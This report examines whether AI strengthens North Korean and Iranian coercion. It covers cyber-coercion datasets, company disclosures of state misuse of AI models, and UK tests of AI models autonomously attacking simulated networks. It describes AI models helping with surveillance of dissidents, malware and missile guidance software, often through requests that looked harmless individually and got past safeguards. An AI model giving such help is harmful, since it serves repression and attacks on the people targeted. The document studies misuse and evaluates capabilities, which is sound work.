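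North Korea has also received aid, much of it in return for promises to limit its nuclear programme. Under a 1994 agreement it froze its plutonium production, and the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and help with two power reactors, which were never finished. American food and energy aid between 1995 and 2008 came to more than $1.3 billion, although much of the food was a response to famine. This was a kind of coercive bargain, since the alternative to paying was a larger weapons programme. Most of North Korea's bargaining power came from the prospect of a bomb, and inspectors could check whether the reactor was running. But a state that offered to freeze a dangerous AI project would have trouble proving that it had kept no copy of the system.

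Political concessions to North Korea have been modest and easy to reverse. The United States took it off the list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2008 and put it back in 2017. In 2018 Trump met Kim Jong Un and suspended large military exercises with South Korea, which later resumed. In Hanoi in 2019, Kim offered to dismantle the Yongbyon nuclear complex in return for relief from the main UN sanctions, but Trump refused. The Security Council had repeatedly tightened those sanctions as North Korea's arsenal grew. North Korea earned Russia's more recent help through trade, by supplying shells and soldiers for the war in Ukraine.

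North Korean agents bombed a South Korean government delegation in Burma in 1983 and an airliner in 1987, long before North Korea had nuclear weapons, and South Korea did not go to war. In 2010, when the North had nuclear weapons, it shelled a South Korean island, killing four people, and the South's response was limited. Some people think the arsenal lets North Korea attack its neighbour without much fear of punishment, but the earlier bombings suggest that the arsenal may not explain the South's restraint.

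### How often cyber operations win concessions

The best-known dataset on cyber coercion, by Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen, Ryan Maness and their collaborators, covers operations between rival states. In *Cyber Strategy*, a talk on the book of the same name he wrote with Jensen and Maness, Valeriano (2018) reported that disruption, espionage and degradation all usually fail to win concessions. Disruption means harassment such as knocking a website offline, and degradation means damaging or destroying part of the target's network or its functions.

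The Cato Institute's *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* counts 272 operations in the dataset from 2000 to 2016. Only 11 of them, or 4%, seem to have produced even a temporary political concession. All 11 also involved other pressure, such as sanctions, negotiations or military threats, so nobody can tell how much the hacking added. Most of the 11 were part of long American counter-espionage campaigns, usually against China or Russia. The United States, which had the most other means of pressure, therefore had most of the apparent successes, which is discouraging for an isolated state that hopes to coerce others by hacking.

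The next version of the dataset runs to 2020. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* lists 433 incidents in it, while *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023) lists 429. As the dataset grew from 266 incidents to 433, the share with concessions fell from 4.5% to 2.8%. Both percentages equal about 12 incidents, so the 167 added incidents seem to have brought almost no new concessions.

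These rates understate how often cyber coercion succeeds. About 61% of the 433 incidents were espionage, which normally involves no demand. If every concession had come from the other 169 or so incidents, the success rate would be about 7%, and not all of those incidents were attempts at coercion. *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes* argues more generally against judging cyber campaigns by whether they coerce, because a state can gain a strategic advantage without forcing anyone to give in.

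EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents V.1.2* (2024) is much larger, with 2,889 incidents, and *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0* contained 16,382 events by February 2026. But larger datasets help measure coercion only if researchers also establish what each attacker demanded and whether the target complied.

AI might improve the attacker's chances by making sophisticated attacks cheaper. The 2018 book *Cyber Strategy*, as quoted in a Comment Central review, concludes that only costly, complex degradation attacks tend to produce concessions. These made up about 15% of the operations up to 2016. If AI let a small team carry out many of them, cyber coercion might succeed more often than its past record suggests.

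### Sony Pictures, 2014

In June 2014 North Korea called *The Interview*, a Sony comedy about a plot to kill Kim Jong Un, an act of war and promised retaliation if the United States allowed its release. On 24 November hackers who called themselves the Guardians of Peace disabled thousands of computers at Sony Pictures. Over the next few weeks they published private emails, employees' personal data and unreleased films. Executives had received an emailed request for money just before the attack. The hackers' first public demand that Sony stop the film came on 8 December.

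Sony at first kept to its plan to release the film. On 16 December the hackers threatened violence against cinemas and told people to remember 11 September 2001. American officials said they had no credible evidence of a plot, but the largest cinema chains withdrew, and the next day Sony cancelled the Christmas release. The threat of physical violence had stopped the release within about a day, after weeks of digital damage had failed to do so. The hackers then offered the assurance that a coercive bargain needs, promising that Sony's remaining data would be safe as long as the film never appeared in any form.

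The success lasted less than a week. On 19 December the FBI blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility, and President Obama said Sony had made a mistake. Sony reversed its decision on 23 December. The film opened in about 300 independent cinemas and online, where it earned some $40 million, and nobody attacked the audiences. North Korea had kept the film out of the big chains and frightened Sony, but had also given the film a great deal of publicity. In January the United States imposed new sanctions.

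### American banks, 2011–2013

From December 2011 to mid-2013, attackers flooded the websites of large American banks with traffic, which stopped customers from reaching their accounts. The attacks became almost weekly in September 2012. US prosecutors later charged seven Iranians who worked for companies linked to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. According to the indictment, the campaign hit 46 companies, mostly in finance, on at least 176 days and cost them tens of millions of dollars.

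A group called the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters claimed responsibility for the attacks, which began in September 2012, and demanded the removal of *Innocence of Muslims*, an anti-Islamic video, from YouTube. The banks could not meet the demand because they did not control YouTube. In January 2013 the group announced a pause because a widely viewed copy of the video had disappeared, but it resumed within weeks because other copies remained. American officials suspected that Iran was behind the attacks and was retaliating for sanctions and for the Stuxnet malware that sabotaged its uranium enrichment plant. If they were right, the attackers concealed their real demand, so Washington could not accept or refuse it.

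The bank attacks led to no known change in American policy. Iran got limited sanctions relief in November 2013, but this came through negotiations in which it accepted limits on its nuclear programme, months after the attacks had stopped. The attacks may have reminded American officials that Iran could retaliate, but no public evidence shows that they affected the terms of the deal.

### Albania, 2022

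Albania shelters about 3,000 members of the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an exiled Iranian opposition group that Tehran regards as a terrorist organisation. On 15 July 2022, about a week before a planned MEK conference, a cyberattack forced the Albanian government to take down its online public services. Hackers using the name HomeLand Justice claimed responsibility and published stolen documents. They complained that Albanian taxes were supporting terrorists, implicitly demanding that Albania stop hosting the MEK.

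The organisers postponed the conference but cited a terrorist threat, so the cyberattack may not have been the reason. Albania let the group stay, broke off diplomatic relations with Iran in September and gave the embassy staff 24 hours to leave. According to the Modern War Institute, Albania also considered invoking Article 5, NATO's promise of collective defence. Another attack within days disrupted the police system for recording border crossings. The United States put sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry.

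Albania may have made a concession in June 2023, when its police raided the MEK's camp and seized computers because they suspected residents of breaking a promise to stay out of politics. Iran may have welcomed the raid, but whether Iranian pressure contributed to it is unknown. Even if it did, Iran lost its embassy and waited almost a year to get part of what it wanted from one of the poorest members of NATO.

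### How far this record applies to AI

If AI mainly improves cyberattacks, a North Korean or Iranian demand for a major change in another government's policy would probably fail. It might also lead to sanctions and diplomatic isolation, as happened in 2014 and 2022. Demands on companies would be more likely to succeed, particularly when another business has to share the risk, as the cinemas did. The nuclear record suggests that even a very large increase in the harm a state can do may not make other governments give way.

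These records miss coercion that works without a public demand. On the day Sony cancelled its film, New Regency dropped a planned thriller set in North Korea, although the hackers had made no public demand about it. The case is known only because the project had already been announced. A studio that quietly rejects a script, or a ministry that shelves a new sanction for fear of retaliation, leaves no record for researchers to count. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to allow for this with a model that estimated both whether a state would make a threat and whether the threat would succeed, and they still found that nuclear weapons gave no advantage. But the model can only compare recorded threats with situations in which researchers saw none.

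The cyber record also contains no catastrophe. On its severity scale of one to ten, where ten means mass death, no incident up to 2020 scored above six. The record therefore cannot show how a government would respond if an AI-assisted attack shut down its hospitals for a month. A secret AI capability might also produce the kind of surprise that Downes and Glaser think can make a threat work. The Japanese case is a weak basis for confidence, though, because Japan was already losing the war and the Soviet Union attacked it in the same week as the atomic bombings. Historians still argue about whether the bombings or the Soviet attack mattered more.

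Nuclear weapons and malware also do little for a country beyond helping it to spy, steal, fight or threaten. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that can change most parts of an economy. If a country came to depend on a foreign AI service to run its banks and factories, the service's owner could threaten to switch it off. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data would not cover such a threat, because they include only threats of military force. North Korea could hardly use this kind of coercion, since it has almost no foreign customers to cut off.

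## What North Korea and Iran have been seen doing with AI

AI use happens out of sight, so most of what the public knows about it comes from companies. AI companies look for suspicious requests on their services, work out who sent them, close the accounts and publish some of what they learn. After an attack, security companies examine malware, servers or fake profiles for signs that the attackers used AI to help make them.

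### What the companies can and cannot see

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of its Claude AI models that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the cases because they were notable or new, and it warns that they are not typical. Readers therefore can't tell from the number of Iranian cases how common Iranian misuse is, or whether Iran uses AI more than a country with fewer cases.

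Careless users are probably overrepresented in these cases too. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the people behind three Iranian propaganda accounts hid their location when they signed up, but they then repeatedly told Claude their cities, employers and jobs. A more disciplined agency would reveal less to investigators. Anthropic similarly regards openly malicious requests about biology as a sign that the user is not very sophisticated.

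An AI company also sees only one stage of the work. It can see someone writing propaganda but not how many people believe it, and it can read the software for a rocket without knowing what hardware the developers have. Security companies see the finished attack and have to use clues, such as emojis in the code, to guess whether AI contributed. A careful programmer can delete the emojis, so their absence proves little.

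The companies also have commercial interests. Microsoft and Recorded Future sell security products, and alarming cases are good advertising for them. Anthropic devotes part of its report to accusing Chinese competitors of copying its models. But it also discloses embarrassing facts, such as that Claude refused openly stated requests to profile people in Iran while complying with many requests for software to do the profiling.

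North Korea and Iran also appear to be moving towards AI models that run on private computers. Neither kind of company can observe this use unless an investigator happens to find the computer.

### North Korea: wages and stolen cryptocurrency

North Korea's best-documented use of AI is to get its people hired. In March 2026 Microsoft described how groups it calls Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet support North Koreans who take remote technology jobs under false identities. AI suggests names that fit a claimed nationality, summarises job advertisements and helps tailor a CV to each one. It also produces photographs, and voice-changing software disguises the applicant's accent during interviews. Once hired, the worker uses AI for ordinary tasks such as answering colleagues' emails and writing code, which helps them keep the job, and the scheme pays only as long as they do.

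Microsoft has disrupted thousands of accounts connected with these workers, although one person can run many accounts. A UN panel reported in 2024 that they brought in an estimated $250 million to $600 million a year. Nobody has published a figure for how much of this income depends on AI, and the scheme began before current chatbots.

Coral Sleet also uses AI coding tools to write and rewrite malware and to build websites for fake companies. Microsoft saw early experiments with AI agents, though not yet on a large scale. These agents carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one, but people still chose the aims and targets.

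The cryptocurrency thefts involve far more money. Hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, the same North Korean group it blames for the Binance theft. The analysis company Chainalysis estimated that North Korea stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, and at least $6.75 billion in total up to the end of that year. The $6.3 billion taken from Binance in October 2026 nearly equals that total. The FBI has recovered $1.2 billion of it, but about $5.1 billion is still missing. For comparison, South Korea's central bank estimates North Korea's national income at roughly $30 billion a year.

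AI's role in these thefts is mostly assumed. Investigators traced the Bybit theft to a compromised computer at a software supplier, which could have been done without AI, and the size of the Binance theft isn't by itself evidence of AI use either. Companies have, however, documented the use of AI to approach victims. Microsoft lists Sapphire Sleet, a group known for targeting cryptocurrency businesses, among those that use AI to prepare convincing job offers and financial opportunities. The South Korean security company Genians found fake investment reports that looked AI-generated. A more convincing lure could well be the start of a large theft, but both companies published before the Binance theft, so their findings cannot show whether AI helped with that one.

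### Kimsuky's private models and the AI drones

Genians found the fake reports while investigating Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group. NDTV's *North Korean Hackers Develop AI Tools To Automate Cyberattacks* summarises Genians' August 2026 findings, which include programs for running AI models on Kimsuky's own machines. The group had also collected software for searching documents with AI, building agents, turning speech into text and writing code. These tools would let it sort stolen documents without sending them to an outside company.

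Genians concludes that Kimsuky is going beyond AI-written phishing messages and building the capacity to use AI in malware development, data analysis and automated attacks. Nobody has independently verified this. The programs in question are free for anyone to install, and having them does not show how Kimsuky has used them. Models that run on ordinary hardware are also weaker than the best commercial ones, though the gap depends on how far open-weight models lag behind.

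The finding still matters because outsiders may see less of the group's AI use in future. Microsoft and OpenAI had earlier caught Kimsuky, which Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet, using language models to research publicly known software flaws. OpenAI could detect this because the requests went through its service. If the group now sends the same requests to a model on its own server, no AI company will see them.

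North Korea also says its weapons use AI. In March 2025, state media reported that Kim Jong Un had watched a test of AI-equipped attack drones. Outsiders cannot examine the drones, so they cannot tell whether the drones can recognise a tank by themselves or have little more than an autopilot. North Korea runs some image-analysis and drone software on older processors, as 38 North describes, so a modest version of the claim is plausible. Iran made similar claims before the 2026 war, but evidence emerged for hardly any of them once the fighting began.

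### Iran: espionage

One Iranian operator used Claude to build a system that profiled hundreds of people in Israel and in Jewish organisations abroad. The operator already had a list of targets, and the system added whatever it could find in public sources. The operator also used Claude to make malware harder to recognise.

Another operator gathered information about American warships in the region. According to Anthropic, the resulting handbooks tracked naval positions, listed US personnel named in the captions of public military photographs and catalogued known weaknesses in shipboard equipment. The operator wanted recommendations on what to target. All the material was public, but the AI did the work of compiling it, and a navy relies partly on nobody having the time to do that. Anthropic banned the account and passed its findings to governments. It reports no attack that used the handbooks.

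Google reported in February 2026 that the Iranian group APT42 was using Google's Gemini model to develop hacking tools and research ways of exploiting software, according to Recorded Future. The group also gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona that would get the target talking. Google had earlier caught another Iranian group, MuddyWater, experimenting with Gemini, which supports the suspicion that AI wrote part of the MuddyWater program with emojis in it.

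Security companies have found traces of AI in the code of two more groups. Dust Specter attacked Iraq's foreign ministry, and Nimbus Manticore posed as aviation and software companies during the war. A third group, which the French company HarfangLab calls RedKitten, used fake lists of dead protesters to infect the computers of Iranian activists. HarfangLab was confident that AI had helped the hackers, but it thought their work was hasty and found that AI had not made up for their weak technical understanding. The Iranian government's responsibility is less certain in this case, because HarfangLab sees only a resemblance between RedKitten and known Iranian state hackers.

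Recorded Future concludes that AI made Iranian hackers faster without giving them fundamentally new abilities. This seems right for the first half of 2026. The Iranians mostly used Claude as an engineer or researcher. In most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's report, AI went further and carried out or coordinated parts of the attack, but the prominent examples involve Russian and Chinese speakers and criminal groups.

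### Iran: repression and propaganda

Much of the recorded Iranian activity targets Iran's own citizens. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it links with high confidence to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit used Claude to build surveillance tools, including a browser add-on that looked like a prayer-times program and harvested people's identities from social networks.

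Both units fed a shared system called Arman. Each person's file contained their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, along with a section for "action". Claude reduced the number of clerks and programmers the government needed for this work, which many governments have done without AI.

Another Iranian operator built malware and fake login pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, obviously malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently on requests that looked harmless individually. The operator behind the research on American ships had also used Claude to design parts of a system for tracking Iranians through their number plates and phones.

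Organisations linked to Iran's security services have operated the Russian facial recognition system FindFace since August 2019, according to leaked company records that the journalism network Forbidden Stories obtained. The system can also map a person's relationships. The evidence that the authorities used it against the protests of January 2026 is strong but indirect, partly because Iran cut off the internet for 88 days. Recorded Future found no newly documented AI deployment in that crackdown.

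Recorded Future judges that AI has been most useful to Iran in propaganda. The best-known examples are videos showing Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu as Lego figures. Their maker, Explosive Media, describes itself as independent, but its representative told the BBC that the Iranian government is a customer. Explosive Media can produce a two-minute video in about 24 hours with AI. Iranian diplomatic accounts posted AI-made jokes about American leaders and drew nearly a billion views in 50 days, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies online influence.

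Other operations disguised who was behind them. Storm-2035, a network of fake accounts, had been posting about Scottish independence and against the British monarchy. It switched to defending Iran within 24 hours of the first strikes on 28 February. The three propaganda accounts that Anthropic closed belonged to people working in or for named Iranian state institutions. They used Claude to write manuals and campaign plans in six languages, hoped to expand to 20, and attributed false claims about the war to American research institutes. Someone working near one of the surveillance units cloned the voices of three Iranian writers and prepared messages in advance for the Supreme Leader's succession.

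Anthropic rates the reach of the three state institutions' campaign at level three of six, meaning that it spread across several platforms. Most of the influence operations in the report, regardless of country, attracted little genuine attention. The exceptions usually had backing from a broadcaster or state media outlet, which suggests that finding an audience is harder than producing content.

Iran's opponents use the same methods. People linked to the MEK, the exiled opposition group that Albania shelters, had Claude imitate a real activist on Telegram and talk to his contacts inside Iran, who apparently didn't know they weren't talking to him. They also compiled profiles of Iranians, including their arrest histories. Another account, which Anthropic links to an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company, was building a system to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location and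 political loyalty.

### Attacks on machinery

People fear attacks on water plants and power stations more than fake CVs. Iran-linked hackers attacked industrial equipment several times in 2026, but the evidence that AI contributed is uneven.

| Target in 2026 | Suspect | Evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vyncs, a US vehicle-tracking service (April) | Ababil of Minab, probably tied to Iran's intelligence ministry | ChatGPT reportedly helped to refine the script that deleted databases |
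| Israeli food plant (May) | Cyber Isnaad Front, backed by Iran | None direct |
| 30 water systems in Minnesota (July) | Indications of Iranian involvement | None reported |
| Siemens controllers in US energy, water and farming (August warning) | Not named | US agencies say AI helped the attackers develop their tools |
| More than 700 French shops (October) | A unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to France | None direct, though a related group runs AI tools |
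| US water utilities and British energy sector (November report) | CyberAv3ngers | The group has AI tools, but exposed equipment explains the access |

The August warning is the best evidence that AI is being used in attacks on industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and other US agencies said AI was sharply reducing the skill and time such attacks require. The agencies didn't say who was responsible. Anyone who blames Iran for the August attacks, or attributes the Minnesota attack to AI, is combining two separate pieces of evidence.

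On 11 and 12 October someone changed the settings of refrigeration equipment at shops across France, causing fires and spoiling food worth tens of millions of euros. France blamed Shahid Kaveh, part of the Revolutionary Guard's cyber command. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports that Recorded Future believes CyberAv3ngers probably belongs to the same unit, but that the company has not connected the group's servers to the French attacks.

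In October 2024, OpenAI closed accounts it linked to CyberAv3ngers, after the group had used ChatGPT to research industrial controllers. Two years later, Recorded Future found, on servers the group probably uses, chat programs set up for Persian speakers and software for switching between several AI models. Some of the group's other servers exchanged traffic with machines that host Claude. Recorded Future has not confirmed any specific misuse. As with Kimsuky, this change in tools makes the group's AI use harder for any one provider to observe.

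IntelFusions also describes ARTEX, a freely available AI agent that breaks into computer systems largely on its own. Recorded Future counted 1,506 servers running it on 21 October and 2,978 on 19 November, in 58 countries. These are counts of servers, not confirmed attacks. Nothing connects the total to Iran in particular, but Iranian hackers can download ARTEX as easily as anyone else.

Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, published its own study of CyberAv3ngers on 30 November. According to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), the group spent 18 months building tools to interfere with controllers from different manufacturers. In 2023 it mostly displayed slogans on operators' screens, but it has since learned to change how a controller behaves and to show the operator false readings. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate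 Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (2026) also describes a move from one manufacturer's equipment to several. AI may have made this quicker, but the group didn't need it to get in because the owners had left the controllers reachable from the internet.

Breaking into an industrial plant's systems is usually easier than damaging the plant. The attackers at the Israeli food plant understood the refrigeration system well enough to destroy its compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that most attackers lack this kind of engineering knowledge. It gives the example of ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, whose author never finished the part that would have done the damage.

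An AI model that understands refrigeration could help an attacker work out how to wreck a particular plant. So far the public evidence from Iran shows AI helping with a much earlier step, finding vulnerable equipment. Researchers at the security company CloudSEK repeated CyberAv3ngers' research with an AI model and concluded that an attacker could find accessible American controllers in under five minutes.

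### What Iran's leverage in the war rested on

Iran's leverage in the 2026 war came from firing enough missiles and drones at American bases, Israel and the Gulf states to strain their air defences, and from making shipping through the Strait of Hormuz dangerous. It had prepared to do both long before modern AI existed. Recorded Future finds that AI was not a decisive factor in Iran's military successes.

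In the strait, Iran relied on mines, small boats, missiles and boats packed with explosives. The first confirmed attack by an explosive drone boat on a commercial ship hit the tanker MKD Vyom on 1 March. That boat need not have used AI, since an operator could have steered it remotely or set its course in advance, and there is no evidence that the mines used AI. Iran's Revolutionary Guard has planned for this kind of fighting since the late 1980s.

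Between 2023 and early 2025, Iranian commanders advertised AI in several missiles, and in December 2025 the Revolutionary Guard's navy held an exercise that state media described as AI-enhanced. In its statements during the war, the Guard praised massed salvos and the first combat use of a hypersonic missile. It mentioned AI only when threatening to strike Western technology companies and AI data centres in the Gulf. An Israeli strike on 26 March killed the commander who had made most of the claims about AI missiles.

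AI may still have contributed in ways that investigators missed. In June 2025 Ukraine shot down an Iranian-designed drone that Russia had fitted with an Nvidia processor and a thermal camera so it could find a target without satellite navigation. Russia reportedly sent drone components and tactical advice to Iran during the 2026 war, and debris near Dubai carried what looked like Russian factory markings. Recorded Future found no public examination of downed Iranian drones between 28 February and 1 June that identified AI parts. But few such examinations are public, and wreckage would not show whether AI had planned a drone's route.

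The Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported that AI-enhanced satellite images from the Chinese company MizarVision may have helped Iran's Revolutionary Guard identify American and allied military sites in the Gulf. If so, the AI came from China rather than Iran's own AI industry.

Iran could still have closed the strait and hit its neighbours without any of this AI, and the Americans would still have had a reason to negotiate. No AI system that Iran is known to have could have put pressure on the world's oil supply comparable to closing the strait.

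Propaganda is the most plausible exception, because it can make it easier for the other side's leaders to give way. The analysis company Cyabra found 47 fake accounts that spread AI-generated videos of American military funerals, distressed soldiers and grieving families, which drew more than 40 million views. The videos were meant to turn Americans against the war. But view counts don't measure whether people changed their minds, and real casualties and fuel prices could also have swayed them. Nobody has shown that the videos affected the ceasefire in April or the memorandum in June.

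Fabricated battle scenes are even less useful against a government. On 1 March, Iran claimed to have hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, as an AI-generated video of the ship on fire circulated. The US Navy knew whether its carrier was on fire. Such a video may impress Iranians or alarm Americans, but it cannot convince the Pentagon that Iran can sink ships. If it affects the Pentagon at all, it may make officials there less likely to believe Iran's next claim.

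### The missile cell in Yemen

The most serious weapons case in this region comes from northern Yemen, where Anthropic found a group working on three projects. The first was a guided rocket that would home in on its target in the last part of its flight. The second was a multi-stage ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, about the distance from northern Yemen to Tel Aviv. The third was a family of missiles called R2000, including a version with a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres on its way down at more than five times the speed of sound.

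The Houthis, an armed movement that Iran supports, control most of northern Yemen. Anthropic doesn't name the organisation behind the cell. The Houthis have fired long-range missiles at Israel since 2023, so a missile with this range would not be new to the area. Writing the guidance software locally could still matter to a group that depends on foreign designs and parts.

The cell used Claude in place of software engineers to write programs that track a rocket's position and keep it steady and on course. Its members ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the first copy's work. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The cell already had hardware and some experience with it, so this was not a case of AI enabling beginners to build rockets.

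The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the group was asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. The failure is weak evidence about the quality of Claude's code, since a rocket can also fail because of its motor, its fins or a loose wire. Engineers also learn from failed tests, and the group could use Claude to go through the results.

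Anthropic banned the accounts and shared what it knew with governments and other companies. By then, the cell had built a simulation toolkit that works offline, without Claude or commercial engineering software. A simulator lets engineers test a change to the guidance program without firing a rocket. The bans could not take away the toolkit or what the members had learned. Nobody outside the cell knows how good the toolkit is, or whether the members can improve it on their own.

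A missile like the one wanted by the cell that used Claude can support a demand. From November 2023 the Houthis attacked ships in the Red Sea with missiles and drones they already had, and said they would stop when Israel ended its war in Gaza. The cell is not known to have threatened anyone.

### How many cases involve a demand

The companies have described 19 North Korean, Iranian and Yemeni cases in which they document or strongly suspect the use of AI, counting each campaign or set of tools once. Sabotage has its own row. Several cases could go in two rows, so each appears under its main purpose.

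| Purpose | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Money | False remote workers; Coral Sleet's malware and fake companies | 2 |
| Espionage | Kimsuky; APT42; MuddyWater; Dust Specter; Nimbus Manticore; profiles of Israelis; research on US warships | 7 |
| Repression | The two Arman units; malware for use inside Iran; RedKitten; FindFace | 4 |
| Propaganda | The three state institutions; wartime videos and images; Storm-2035 | 3 |
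| Sabotage | The attack on Vyncs; CyberAv3ngers' AI tools | 2 |
| Weapons work | The Yemeni missile cell | 1 |
| Coercion | None | 0 |

None of the 19 is known to involve a demand backed by a threat. The clearest demands of the period were made without AI. Ghalibaf's December warning about Gulf oil exports, for example, rested on Iran's ability to stop ships. The slogans that CyberAv3ngers put on screens in 2023 declared all Israeli-made equipment a legitimate target, which comes close to demanding that people stop using it. But that was before the group's known use of ChatGPT.

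Some of North Korea's fake workers already extort companies, and this is where AI is most likely to be used to help make a demand. Microsoft reports that hackers use AI to set ransom amounts and write ransom notes, although it doesn't attribute this to North Korea.

The count is zero partly because of how companies gather this evidence. An AI provider might see someone compile a handbook on American warships, but a government would deliver any threat based on it through a diplomat or a speech. Even the target might not know that AI had helped, since a threat to a city's water supply sounds the same whether a person or a model found the weak point.

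Some of the 19 could be preparation for coercion. CyberAv3ngers' work on water controllers would help a government threaten a city later, and the naval handbooks would help in a confrontation at sea. Both would be just as useful for an attack without warning. Until Iran uses them to back a demand, nobody outside its government can tell which purpose it has in mind, and its commanders may not have decided.

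## What controlled tests show AI can add to an attacker

The North Korean and Iranian cases show AI speeding up work that people were already doing, but not by how much, because nobody watched the same hackers do the same job without it. A controlled test can make that comparison, although many of the best-known tests compare one AI model with another instead.

### A simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds imitation computer networks called cyber ranges and has AI models try to take them over. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. A complete attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take people about 20 hours.

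In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, though, two equally good versions of Mythos Preview would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time by chance.

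The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed because it got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure was weak evidence of how skilled it was with industrial equipment.

The Last Ones is easier than many real targets. The models start with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems. The lack of defenders matters a great deal for coercion, because a state that threatens a power company may have to keep its access for as long as its demand stands, whereas a thief may need to go unnoticed for only a few hours.

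### A network with no planted way in

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had no deliberate route in, unlike earlier ranges, which contained a weak path for the models to find. The new range also followed many recommended security practices.

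OpenAI's two newest models solved the UK's hardest cyber test every time they finished a run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Range | Successful runs |
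|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

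The test still favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team. Some protections were off for technical reasons, and the network's software updates dated from before September. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials.

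AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. A bigger budget or a human guiding the model might produce better results. That is a reasonable judgement about the models, but Zero Energy was an undefended network, and a security team might have stopped the attacks that succeeded there.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, against 85%. On evading detection it scored 52%, about the same as the older model's 51%. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

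This seems to contradict AISI, which describes Zero Energy as hardened. The two evaluators probably mean different things by the word, since Zero Energy lacked some protections that a well-run company would have. The definition matters for OpenAI's "Critical" rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model qualifies if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI thinks its results support that rating for both Astra models, but someone who reserves "hardened" for networks with an alert security team would want another test first.

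Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, says the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he considers it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Many real networks are less secure than the simulated one, and a state that wants to do damage may choose a weakly defended target, such as a hospital with poor security, over a well-defended bank.

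### Autonomy and uplift

AISI's ranges measure autonomy, meaning what a model can do by itself. AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. A highly autonomous model can give an expert team little uplift if the team could already break into the same networks. A model that fails to finish an attack alone can still save a team weeks of work.

North Korea already has hackers capable of stealing billions of dollars, so AI may help it mainly by letting it attempt more attacks. At $168 a network, attempts on 1,000 networks would cost $168,000, if real networks took as much effort as Zero Energy. The hackers who would otherwise do that work could then concentrate on the few targets that matter most for a threat. A poorer group with no expert hackers could attempt attacks that it previously couldn't carry out.

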